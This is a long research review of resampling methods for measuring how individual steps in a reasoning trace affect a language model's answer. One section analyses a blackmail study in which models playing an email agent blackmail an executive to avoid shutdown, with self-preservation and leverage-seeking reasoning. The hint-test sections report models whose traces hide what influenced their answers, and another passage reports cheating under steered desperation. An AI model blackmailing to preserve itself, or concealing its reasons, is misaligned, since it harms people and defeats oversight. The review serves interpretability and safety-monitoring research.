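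The filter might partly explain why calculations get low importance scores. Replacing a calculation with the same one but a different number would reveal its importance, but the filter probably discards many of these replacements as too similar to the original. In the remaining rollouts, the model did something else at that point and could still do the calculation later. Unfiltered scores avoid this problem, so a comparison of sentence types should report both filtered and unfiltered scores.

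Even a replacement that passes the filter may only delay the original idea, because the filter checks one sentence and the model can write the missing content a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore also measure a step's resilience.

### Effects on later steps

The same rollouts can show how a step affects later steps. For a step i and a later sentence F, Bogdan and colleagues calculate

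importance of i for F = P(a sentence like F appears, with i in place) − P(a sentence like F appears, with a different replacement)

A rollout contains "a sentence like F" if at least one of its sentences has a cosine similarity to F of 0.8 or more. The value is positive if step i makes F more likely and negative if it makes F less likely. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix leaves out the condition that the replacement differ from the original step, and this omission would usually make the effects smaller.

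Their example is a reasoning trace for the question of how many more 4s than 8s appear in a book's page numbers, which run from 1 to 488. The model answered 89 instead of 90 because it counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49. Its plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a sentence like "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. The total of 187 fours lowered the probability of a later check on the hundreds place by 0.22. When the model did write that check, it raised the probability of the final answer sentence by 0.41. The check could only confirm the wrong answer because the mistake was in the units place.

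Some of these effects may be less specific than they look. After "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", five later checking sentences became more likely, by 0.25 to 0.32. The doubt may have led to each of those checks, or it may have made the model write for longer, giving more chances for a match with any common sentence, such as "Let me go through each step again". Comparing the match rates for sentences unrelated to the doubt would distinguish these explanations.

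### A signed measure

Du and colleagues drop both the filter and the KL divergence. They treat the model as a reinforcement learning policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, where an action is one step of reasoning. Each finished rollout earns a reward of 1 or 0. The value of a partial trace s, written V(s), is the expected reward when the model continues from it, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward once step a has been added. The advantage is the difference:

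A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

They consider two rewards. The first is 1 if the rollout ends in a correct answer, and it is the one needed to improve a model. Explaining a particular answer requires the second, which is 1 if the rollout ends in the same answer as the original trace, right or wrong. They call the score based on this second reward self-advantage. In a trace that ends in a wrong answer, the step that caused the mistake has a positive self-advantage and usually a negative advantage for correctness.

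In their geometry example, the sentence about point A has a self-advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. If all other answers count as one, its resampling importance is

0.52 · ln(0.52/0.94) + 0.48 · ln(0.48/0.06) ≈ 0.69

in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. The table compares this sentence with two invented ones.

| Change in the answers | Advantage | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer rises from 52% to 94% | +0.42 | 0.69 |
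| Chosen answer falls from 48% to 6% | −0.42 | 0.69 |
| Chosen answer stays at 52%; two wrong answers go from 40% and 8% to 8% and 40% | 0 | 0.52 |

KL divergence gives the first two sentences the same score and the third a large one. This can still be useful to a researcher who doesn't know in advance which answers matter and wants to find any change at all. The advantage is easier to interpret when the question is about one answer.

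The self-advantages along a trace also sum to the final value minus the starting value, because Q at one step is V at the next. In the tank problem they are 0, 0.35, 0.03, 0 and 0, which add up to the rise from 60% to 98%. If a trace starts at 98%, a step can raise the chance by at most 2 percentage points unless an earlier step has lowered it. On easy problems, therefore, most steps have an advantage close to zero whatever they contain.

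Du and colleagues conclude from the starting values that thinking mode, in which a model writes a long trace before answering, helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". When they switched it on in Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses whose chance of a correct answer was confidently above one half at every step rose from 24% to 61%. But the starting value comes from rollouts in which the model still writes all its reasoning, so a model that doesn't yet have the answer but reliably works it out would also get a high value. Forcing the model to answer at the start would show whether it already has the answer.

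### Sampling error

Every value is an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. If the true chance is p, the standard error of the difference between two batches of n rollouts is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 rollouts on each side, as Du and colleagues use, and p near one half, the standard error of the difference is 0.10. The difference of 0.42 for the sentence about point A is more than four times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. A difference of 0.15 could easily be chance.

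A researcher needs about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²p(1 − p)/δ² rollouts on each side to detect a difference of δ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) sets δ to 0.05, its rounded figure for the average change between neighbouring points in a trace, and gets about 1,600. The table applies the formula to a trace of 144 sentences, with p = 0.5.

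| Smallest difference detected | Rollouts at each point | Rollouts for 144 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 50 | 7,200 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 14,400 |
| 0.10 | about 390 | about 56,000 |
| 0.05 | about 1,600 | about 230,000 |

Some published effects are below these limits. Bogdan and colleagues say that four earlier sentences in the page-number trace have a sizeable influence on a later expression of doubt, with effects of 0.06 to 0.12. With 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error is up to 0.07, so the smallest of these effects is hard to distinguish from zero.

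Testing many steps produces more false positives. If a trace has 300 steps and none of them affects the answer, a test at the 5% level will still flag about 15. Even with 144 such steps and 50 rollouts at each point, the largest apparent effect will typically be close to 0.3, which is about the size many researchers would consider interesting. Neighboring steps also share a batch of rollouts, so if that batch happens to contain too many correct answers, the step before it will seem to help and the step after it will seem to do harm.

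### Looking for lasting changes

Taking more rollouts at each step requires a lot of compute, so Du and colleagues combine rollouts from neighbouring steps. They assume that the chance of reaching the answer stays level for a stretch of steps, jumps, and then stays level again. Under this assumption, all the rollouts within a stretch estimate the same chance. A stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 rollouts, and the difference between two such stretches has a standard error of only 0.02.

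1. An algorithm called PELT divides the trace into level stretches. It looks for the division that best fits the observed counts, with a penalty for every boundary. Du and colleagues set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated flat traces receive any boundary.
2. For each boundary, they calculate the probability that the true jump is larger than 0.1, given the combined counts on both sides. They keep the boundary if this probability is at least 95%.
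3. They check that the counts place the jump at exactly one step. If a neighbouring step fits almost as well, they discard the boundary.

They call a step consequential if it passes. For self-advantage, the first stage found 17,310 boundaries, of which 10,061 were large enough and 7,563 also had a definite location. The median jump among these was about 0.31.

They compared the method with separate tests at each step on simulated traces that either were flat or contained one jump.

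| Method | Finds a jump of 0.15 | Finds a jump of 0.2 | Finds a jump of 0.3 | Flat traces with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoints | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | under 0.04% |
| Separate tests | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
| Separate tests, corrected for their number | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% | at most 0.2% |

The simulation favours the changepoint method because the simulated traces satisfy its assumption exactly. Du and colleagues' test on real traces is more convincing. They split the 50 rollouts at each point in half, chose the consequential steps using one half, and checked them on the other. Of the steps the changepoint method chose, 97% to 99% passed again, compared with 10% to 36% of those chosen by testing each step separately, so most of what separate testing finds at this sample size is evidently noise.

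A change that replicates is real, but a single step may not have caused it. In simulations where the chance climbed gradually over five steps, the method still assigned the whole rise to one step 81% of the time, and that result would replicate too. In real traces, 11% to 15% of the supposedly level stretches contained a detectable trend, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Du and colleagues estimate that 4% to 13% of traces contain something like a gradual climb in self-advantage, with the highest figure for thinking mode. The method also can't detect a change that lasts for only one step, although they report that such changes are very rare.

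#### How rare consequential steps are

With thinking mode off, 1.8% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's responses were consequential. This figure comes from held-out responses to the five sets of mathematics problems that Du and colleagues also used to train models to predict importance from the text. On a sixth set, the figure was 2.3%. With thinking mode on, it was about 0.5% on traces from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. These traces typically had about 300 steps, so one or two steps per trace were consequential.

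These percentages depend on the definition. The method misses about half of all jumps of 0.15, and the location requirement removes a quarter of the boundaries that are large enough. More importantly, many small steps can together change the answer without any one of them reaching 0.1, so finding that only one step in 200 is consequential doesn't mean that a user could delete the other 199. When the thinking model gave a wrong answer, it reached that answer gradually in 59% of cases and through one dominant jump in 24%.

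The consequential steps also differ somewhat in kind from the sentences that Bogdan and colleagues found important. In correct responses with thinking mode on, expressions of doubt again ranked near the top, but so did calculations. Advantage involves no similarity filter, so we would expect calculations to rank higher on this measure if the filter had hidden some of their importance. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because Du and colleagues used a much smaller model, different problems, and paragraphs instead of sentences.

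### What it costs

A rollout from a random point in a 4,200-token trace generates about 2,100 tokens on average, if the completed trace is as long as the original. The 14,400 rollouts needed to score an average trace therefore take about 30 million tokens, and the 20 traces in Bogdan and colleagues' main experiment take about 600 million. Detecting single-step differences of 0.05 would take nearly 500 million tokens for one trace. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens for each GPT-3.5 response, which cost about two dollars, and limited themselves to 30 questions per task.

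The compute needed for resampling also affects which traces get studied and how well. Du and colleagues left out thinking traces with more than 600 steps, which removed 19% of the traces, and the longest traces may well be those in which the model struggled most. They also point to an earlier method for training reward models that used eight rollouts per step, generated by a different model from the one that wrote the trace. With eight rollouts, the standard error of a difference is 0.25. That may be good enough for training, where errors average out over many examples, but not for explaining one answer. Wei and colleagues also object to the amount of compute required.

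If values stay level for long stretches, a researcher could avoid most of the rollouts by measuring every tenth step first, then measuring the steps in between only where the value changes. This would miss any rise and fall within a single interval.

Macar and colleagues save rollouts differently, by measuring the average effect of similar sentences instead of the effect of each one. In their study of résumé screening, they generated 500 traces for each prompt and continued only once from the start of each sentence. They then grouped the sentences into 32 clusters and averaged the change in the chance of a "yes" over each cluster. The decision was yes or no, so they could use a signed difference. One rollout gives almost no information about a single sentence's effect, but the average over a cluster of 400 sentences has a standard error of roughly 0.035. Sentences describing the candidate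 as overqualified were among the common ones that pushed the model strongly towards "no". This is an average effect, and a particular sentence may have had no effect in its own trace.

All these designs require answers that vary. Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B and eight of their prompts because the model's decisions were mixed, with 46% "yes" on average. Bogdan and colleagues kept only problems that their model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. The published scores therefore describe reasoning at the edge of a model's ability, where a single sentence is most likely to change the answer.

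## Steps that return after removal, and answers reached by another route

Resampling removes a step only from its original position, so the model can still write it later. In the tank problem, a model that leaves out the reminder at first may take a third of 240 and write, two sentences later, "Wait, it should be a third of the rest." That rollout will probably still end in 120, but it passes the similarity filter as a rollout without the reminder, so the reminder looks less important than it is.

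Macar and colleagues propose two measures for this problem. Resilience is the number of times a researcher has to remove a step's content by resampling before it stops coming back. Counterfactual++ importance is the effect on the outcome when that content is absent from the entire rest of the trace.

### Counting the returns

The resilience algorithm works as follows:

1. Have the model continue from just before the target sentence.
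2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is most similar to the target.
3. If its cosine similarity to the target is above the median, add one to the count, move to that sentence, and have the model continue again from just before it.
4. Stop when a continuation contains no sentence that similar, or when the count reaches a preset maximum.

Suppose the target is the reminder, and the first continuation opens with "Remember, a third of what remains." The count is now 1. Resampling from there gives "A third of 240 is 80" and then "Wait, it should be a third of the rest", which brings the count to 2. Resampling from the word "Wait" gives "So 100 litres are left", and the model stops without repeating the reminder, so the reminder has a resilience of 2.

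If every resample brought the content back with the same probability r, the average count would be r/(1 − r). A resilience of 1 would then mean that the content returns half the time, and a resilience of 4 that it returns 80% of the time. So even when the count is low, a single resample often fails to remove an idea.

The count also depends on how much text follows the target sentence. The algorithm takes the best match among all later sentences, so a target near the start of a long trace has more possible matches than one near the end. Vague sentences are also easier to match than specific ones. A fair comparison between kinds of sentence would use sentences from similar positions.

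### Counting only the rollouts without the content

Counterfactual importance, as defined earlier, requires only that the replacement sentence differ from the original. Counterfactual++ importance requires that no later sentence resemble the original either:

importance++ = KL(answers when the content never appears ‖ answers with the original sentence)

In the tank problem, 60 of the 100 rollouts began with a sentence that differed from the reminder, and 22 of those 60 ended in 120. Suppose 20 of the 60 contain an equivalent reminder later, and 18 of these end in 120. Of the 40 that never contain one, only 4 end in 120. Using only these 40 rollouts, the rate compared with 95% falls from 37% to 10%, and the score rises from 1.26 to 2.38.

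This assumes that the 40 rollouts differ from the other 20 only in lacking a reminder, but the condition selects rollouts by what happened after the resampled sentence. Suppose a remark has no effect, so that 80% of rollouts are correct with or without it. Among 100 rollouts that start without the remark, 40 run into difficulty, go on longer and contain it later, and 23 of these end correctly. The other 60 are short and never contain it, and 57 of these end correctly. Counterfactual++ importance compares 95% with 80% and gives the remark a score of 0.09 when it should be zero. The bias can also hide a real effect.

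Resampling at each return, as the resilience algorithm does, is better than discarding every rollout in which the content comes back. It keeps the text before the return, so the rollouts that ran into difficulty stay in the sample. In the example, those rollouts would still end correctly 23 times in 40, the total would still be 80%, and the score would be zero. Macar and colleagues use the resilience analysis to find their rollouts, but their formula only sets a condition on the finished text, so it fits either design. A drawback of repeated resampling is that after five forced departures from an idea, the whole trace may be one the model would hardly ever write, even though it sampled every sentence.

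### The blackmail study

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. It is 4:53 pm, and the emails show that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm.

They used four reasoning models: two from Qwen, one from DeepSeek, and a version of Llama adapted by Nvidia. For each model they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail, then ran 100 rollouts for every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function.

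Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at roughly 1 to 4. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points if the outcomes were evenly split between two categories. Sentences that stated a plan scored higher, as did sentences identifying leverage over Kyle, according to March 2026 slides by Macar and colleagues. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence, so the difference appeared only with the stricter counterfactual++ measure.

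The high score for plans is partly built into that measure. One plan sentence proposes an email "making it clear that his affair will be exposed". A model that is going to send a blackmail email will usually write down an idea like this first, so requiring that the plan never appear rules out most blackmail. The result shows that blackmail seldom occurs without a written plan, which is useful to anyone who monitors traces, but it would hold whether the plan caused the decision or only recorded it.

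The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because nothing in the measure forces it to be low. GPT-4.1-mini was told to label a plan as self-preservation if the plan emphasised survival, so if plans matter, some of their influence should have raised the self-preservation score. In a separate test, Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten or resampled self-preservation sentences at various points in the traces, and the blackmail rate hardly changed with either kind. This test doesn't depend on which rollouts happen to avoid the subject.

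However, the numbers are suspiciously small. With 100 rollouts on each side and two common outcomes, chance alone gives an average KL divergence of about 0.01, several times the reported figures. Scores below that level suggest either that the rollouts were pooled across many sentences or that nearly all of them ended the same way. All the original traces ended in blackmail, and if most rollouts did too, an extra sentence about survival had little room to raise the blackmail rate. The figures are also for whole categories, and if they are averages, a mean of 0.003 could come from one sentence in a hundred scoring 0.3 and the rest scoring zero.

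### Sentences about survival and motives for survival

Macar and colleagues conclude, in the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that self-preservation sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". The evidence supports this claim about sentences fairly well. In the body of the paper, they go further and say that the finding challenges the hypothesis that self-preservation drives the behaviour. They then concede in the discussion that the result is not definitive evidence on this, because the measures are black-box and a model's internal representations may not match its text.

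The concession is necessary because resampling leaves the prompt in place. The emails about the wipe stay in the model's context at every token, as does the instruction for Alex to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". If blackmail is likely because of the threat in the emails, a sentence that restates the threat will add almost nothing to that likelihood. The sentence will also be easy to remove, since the model can use the threat in the emails without restating it.

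Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation sentences post-hoc rationalisations, but their low scores don't establish that. A sentence that accurately reports a motive without adding to it would score as low as one that invents a motive afterwards.

They argue that the result extends from sentences to motives because, in a complex scenario, a model has to write down its goals and conclusions to do more than a single forward pass allows. This argument is persuasive for plans, which combine the affair, the deadline and Kyle's authority, but much weaker for a motive that the model can read directly in an email. A more direct test would be to remove the threat of the wipe from the emails and measure how far the blackmail rate falls.

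Work on a different model shows that an internal state can affect this kind of decision. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a pattern of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to the concept of desperation. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed someone in 22% of runs across similar scenarios. Artificially strengthening the desperation pattern raised that rate, and strengthening a pattern for calm lowered it. In a separate set of coding tasks, strengthening desperation led to more cheating, in some cases with no sign of emotion in the text. Desperation is not the same as a wish to survive, and Anthropic did not test the four models in the blackmail study. But given this result, it is unsafe to infer that no internal state behind a sentence has a strong effect just because the sentence itself has a weak one.

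The motive might also be to protect an assigned goal rather than to survive. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) treats such behaviour this way, with goals such as "serve American interests" assigned in the prompt. The prompt in the blackmail study assigns no goal that specific, although one email includes the complaint that Alex "remains heavily aligned" with the company's old approach. A sentence like "Must prevent wipe at all costs" fits both motives, and GPT-4.1-mini would label it self-preservation in either case, so the null result can't distinguish between them.

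### Overdetermined answers

The threat in the emails and the sentence about survival may each be enough to produce the same decision. An outcome is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. The usual example is two stones that hit a window at the same moment. Either stone alone would have broken the window, so removing one at a time would suggest that neither broke it.

The Boolean expression that Du and colleagues discuss is a related case. Suppose it is "(true or false) and not false", and a model works it out like this:

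1. "True or false" is true.
2. "Not false" is true.
3. "True and true" is true.

Every step has an advantage of zero, but a different result at step 1, such as "true or false is false", would probably have led to a wrong answer.

The zero can arise in three ways, which can be distinguished using other measures. The table gives invented figures for a step after which 98% of rollouts succeed. Each gap is how far that rate falls under the stated condition.

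| What happens on resampling | Model writes the step at once | Advantage | Gap if it writes something different | Gap if the content never appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same step again | 99% | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Same content, but later | 40% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| A different solution | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 of the Boolean expression belongs in the top row. A model almost never gets "true or false" wrong, so the rare error, though disastrous, hardly affects the average. Macar and colleagues designed counterfactual++ importance for the middle row, but measuring it there takes many rollouts. With these figures, fewer than one rollout in 100 lacks the content throughout, so collecting 50 such rollouts by sampling alone would take more than 5,000. Only the bottom row is like the broken window, and all three measures are zero there.

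Methods that edit a finished trace have the same problem. The appendix of *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports failed experiments in which researchers deleted single steps, or replaced them with "Let me think...", and left the rest of the trace unchanged. Even without an important step, the model could recover the answer from the others. The researchers then instead kept a chosen group of steps and removed everything else.

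A summary score can penalize a model for this redundancy. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) multiplies the share of steps whose removal changes the answer by one minus the share that are enough to give the answer on their own. The score is zero if no single removal changes the answer, so a model that solves the problem correctly in two ways can get the same score as one that writes six irrelevant sentences.

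A second route to the answer is less common on harder problems. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) takes correct traces on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, and measures how many steps a researcher can cut from the end before the model, made to answer at that point, gets the answer wrong. Across four models, more than 60% of the steps could be cut on both sets. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median trace needed only its first step. On the hardest MATH problems, the share that could be cut was lower, at 46% to 85%.

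These figures show that the model could have reached the answer by a shorter route, but not that it did. Much of the evidence also comes from easy problems. Du and colleagues found that responses to the hard AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to GSM8K and MATH-500 did so less often.

### Whether zero is the right score

Du and colleagues are right to defend the zero in the Boolean example if the question is why this run succeeded when others failed, because every run contained the step. For the same reason, rewarding a step that the model always writes can't teach it anything during training.

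A step can be necessary even if its advantage is zero. When a solution is completely reliable, every step has an advantage of zero, including the ones from which the model computes the answer, and deleting those steps could ruin the solution. For shortening traces, *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) therefore evaluates both whether the reasoning is sufficient for the answer and whether each part of it is necessary. Safety monitoring also needs to take necessity into account. If a model in the blackmail scenario always wrote its plan before sending the threat, the plan would have an advantage near zero, yet a monitor that blocked every such plan might prevent most of the blackmail.

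Unlike advantage, necessity depends on what the model writes in place of the step, as counterfactual importance does. This is a weakness because, for a step as routine as step 1, the alternatives are few and unusual. Necessity also fails in the bottom row of the table, where the model may have used the step but had another solution available.

So zero is the right score for the change a step made, but it doesn't show that the step is unimportant. Reporting how often the model writes the same step again would prevent most of the confusion, and it requires no new rollouts because the existing ones already contain that information. When the advantage is zero, a repetition rate of 99% indicates a routine step that the answer may well depend on, while a rate of 5% indicates a step that the model can usually do without.

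### Restarting from an empty trace

The same doubt applies to everything a model has written so far: perhaps it could have thrown the text away, started again and done just as well. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested this on two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, with 89 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. That gives 178 combinations of model and problem, which Bulut calls cells. The test has four parts:

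1. Run the model once on the problem, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and keep the trace.
2. Cut the trace at a series of points from 16 to 8,192 tokens. From each point, sample four continuations with 1,024 tokens for more reasoning and another 512 for the answer.
3. Have the model solve the problem from an empty trace, with four attempts at each of four budgets: 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.
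4. Compare continuations and restarts that use the same total number of tokens.

For a prefix (the text before the cut) of t tokens and a continuation budget of B tokens, the comparison is

restart advantage = p(t; B) − R(t + B)

where p is the success rate of the continuations and R is the success rate of restarts. A 896-token prefix continued for 1,024 tokens competes with restarts of 1,920 tokens, whose success rate Bulut estimates from the neighbouring budgets.

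The control is needed because a limited token budget can create false breakthroughs. Suppose a solution takes 3,000 tokens of routine work. Continuations limited to 1,024 tokens will fail until about 2,000 tokens are done and succeed from then on, so the success rate jumps at a point where nothing special happened. Bulut saw this with Ministral-3. Some problems seemed to have a breakthrough in the middle of the trace, but when the continuations had 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the trace. The resampling studies described earlier are less exposed to this error because their rollouts run to a final answer.

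Bulut counted a prefix as having value of its own if at least 75% of continuations from it succeeded, the restart advantage was at least 0.5, and fewer than 75% of restarts with 4,096 tokens succeeded. One cell met all three conditions.

| Result | Gemma-4 E4B | Ministral-3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations succeed from the first 16 tokens | 26 | 17 |
| Restarts with 4,096 tokens succeed | 4 | 33 |
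| Continuations succeed, but with no large restart advantage | 3 | 2 |
| Continuations succeed only from the last cut | 0 | 8 |
| Continuations never reliably succeed | 55 | 29 |
| Prefix has value that restarts do not match | 1 | 0 |

The experiment cannot establish that such value is as rare as one cell in 178. A valuable prefix could have developed along the way in only 51 cells, because the continuations never succeeded reliably in 84 and succeeded almost from the first word in 43. Two cells besides the positive one had a restart advantage of at least 0.5 at equal budget, but Bulut classified them differently because a 4,096-token restart also solved the problem. Each success rate is based on only four attempts, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 0.35. The test would therefore often miss a true advantage of 0.3. The single positive cell may also be luck,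 and Bulut says that result needs replication.

Prefixes still had some value. In 13 Ministral-3 cells, continuations did well from the last point tested. Nine of these cells allowed an exact comparison at equal budget, and continuing from the prefix beat restarting in all nine, with a median advantage of 0.31. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since Bulut picked the 13 cells for their successful continuations. At the largest budget measured, restarts reached the 75% threshold in 11 of the 13. Bulut concludes that the accumulated reasoning mostly saved tokens and rarely made an otherwise unreachable answer reachable.

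None of this conflicts with finding that a single sentence had a large effect. If continuations and restarts had no length limit, the restart advantage of a prefix would be its value minus the value of an empty trace, which equals the sum of its steps' advantages. Large effects can cancel in that sum. Suppose a model starts with a 90% chance of success, a mistake lowers it to 30%, and a correction brings it back to 90%. The correction has an advantage of 60 points, but the prefix has a restart advantage of zero. In the trace about the binary digits of 66666, accuracy fell over several sentences before it jumped at sentence 13, so much of that jump may have been recovery of this kind. Conversely, thirty steps that each add 2 points give the prefix a restart advantage of 60 points, even though no step stands out.

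Matching the budgets adds another difference, because the restart gets back the tokens that the prefix used. A long stretch of correct but routine calculation can then have a high restart advantage when tokens are scarce and none when they are plentiful, even though its steps influence an unlimited rollout equally in both cases.

The restart curve is the right measurement for a developer deciding whether to abandon a long run. Bulut added 49 problems after fixing the rules. Leaving out those solved almost at once, the share that Ministral-3 solved from scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4's share stayed at 10% to 12%. Abandoning a promising Ministral-3 trace would therefore mostly waste tokens. On the problems Gemma-4 failed, a longer fresh attempt would rarely have helped. The developer would still have to resample around a sentence to find out whether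 it rescued a particular answer.

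## Influences the written reasoning does not mention

Rollouts and restarts both begin from the original prompt, so they can't show how the prompt affected the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question 20% of the time, but 90% of the time when the prompt includes the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is B." In one run with that sentence, the model writes a page of argument for B, never mentions the professor, and answers B. The advantages of its steps (the changes they make to the chance of answering B) add up to 10 percentage points, from 90% to 100%. Even perfect measurements of these advantages would miss the 70 points that came from the sentence about the professor, because every rollout started from a prompt that included it.

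Deleting the sentence about the professor and rescoring the original words, as AttriCoT can do, doesn't solve the problem either. The finished argument for B would remain, so the answer B would hardly become less likely.

### Hint tests

A hint test adds something to the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, before reasoning models existed. For instance, they arranged the answers to worked examples in a pattern or attributed an answer to someone with authority. The models' answers shifted toward the hinted ones, but their explanations didn't mention the hints.

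In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) followed up on these figures by testing 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to the answer a written hint suggested.

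Young classified these cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a keyword search accepted any trace containing a phrase such as "professor said", and three other models voted on the rest.

| Hint | Cases | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
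| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, the models' scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. But the scores depend heavily on the classifier. A trace that contains "the professor said B, but let me check" passes the keyword search, even if the argument does not depend on the professor. The ranking of models also changes between the two classifiers, although Young describes it as stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with keywords and voting, at 98.9%, and seventh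 with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%.

DeepSeek-R1 had a disclosure rate of 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model explain the gap. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hint and the classifier as well as the model, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

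Young's count of influenced answers also comes from comparing one run without the hint to one run with it. Even at a temperature of zero, a small change to a prompt can change the answer when two answers are almost equally likely. Some answers may therefore have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint's content, and in those cases a trace that leaves out the hint is accurate.

Readers who see only the final response learn much less than those who see the trace. In a rougher keyword count, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the final response summarises the trace and leaves most of it out.

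#### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. Any short text leaves out some of what influenced the model, and the reasons it gives may still be real. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata or black squares marking the suggested answer, the chance hardly rose as k increased.

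Occasional, random disclosure would produce the rise, although they argue that it would not and that the rise therefore points to incomplete reporting. If each response independently had a 5% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 56%. The curve would stay flat only if each response had almost no chance of mentioning it. The objection is still sound, because leaving out one influence doesn't make the rest of a trace false. To find out whether the rest of the trace mattered, a researcher has to intervene on it.

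### Continuing the trace without the hint

Macar and colleagues do this by moving parts of a trace into a prompt that doesn't contain the hint, a method they call transplant resampling. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. The hint was a professor's supposed opinion and always favoured a wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which it raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked by hand one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then processed each trace as follows:

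1. Cut the trace after a sentence.
2. Place the text up to the cut after the same question, with the hint removed.
3. Have the model continue 100 times, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat for every sentence in the trace.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the course of the traces. The model didn't immediately reject the borrowed text, even though its prompt no longer contained the hint. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint's effect is subtle, cumulative and spread across many sentences.

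The design provides good evidence that the text can carry the hint's influence, because the hint itself has been removed. The shape of the curve is harder to interpret, because every trace in the sample ends in the hinted answer, and later sentences in such a trace will tend to favour that answer whether or not the model saw a hint. The design lacks a control set of traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Such traces should exist for any question where the model sometimes makes that mistake without one. If their curves rose just as gradually, the hint would only make an ordinary kind of mistake more frequent.

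Macar and colleagues also found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, and they interpret this as the hint discouraging the model from reconsidering its reasoning. If the figure is based on raw counts, shorter traces could account for part of the drop. The drop also does not show that the missing reconsiderations would have changed the answer. Resampling where they might have occurred, and keeping the continuations that begin with "Wait", would test that.

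#### The same trace with the hint in place

Transplanting shows how the text affects a model that can't see the hint. The results can be very different if the hint stays in the prompt. The table gives invented figures for the trace about the professor.

| Point in the trace | Answers of B, continuing with the hint | Answers of B, continuing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 20% |
| One quarter | 91% | 30% |
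| Halfway | 93% | 45% |
| Three quarters | 96% | 70% |
| End | 100% | 98% |

The first half of the trace adds 3 points with the hint and 25 without it. The gap between the columns is the hint's remaining influence on the answer, beyond what the text already contributes. This gap shrinks from 70 points to 2 as the written argument becomes enough to produce the answer by itself.

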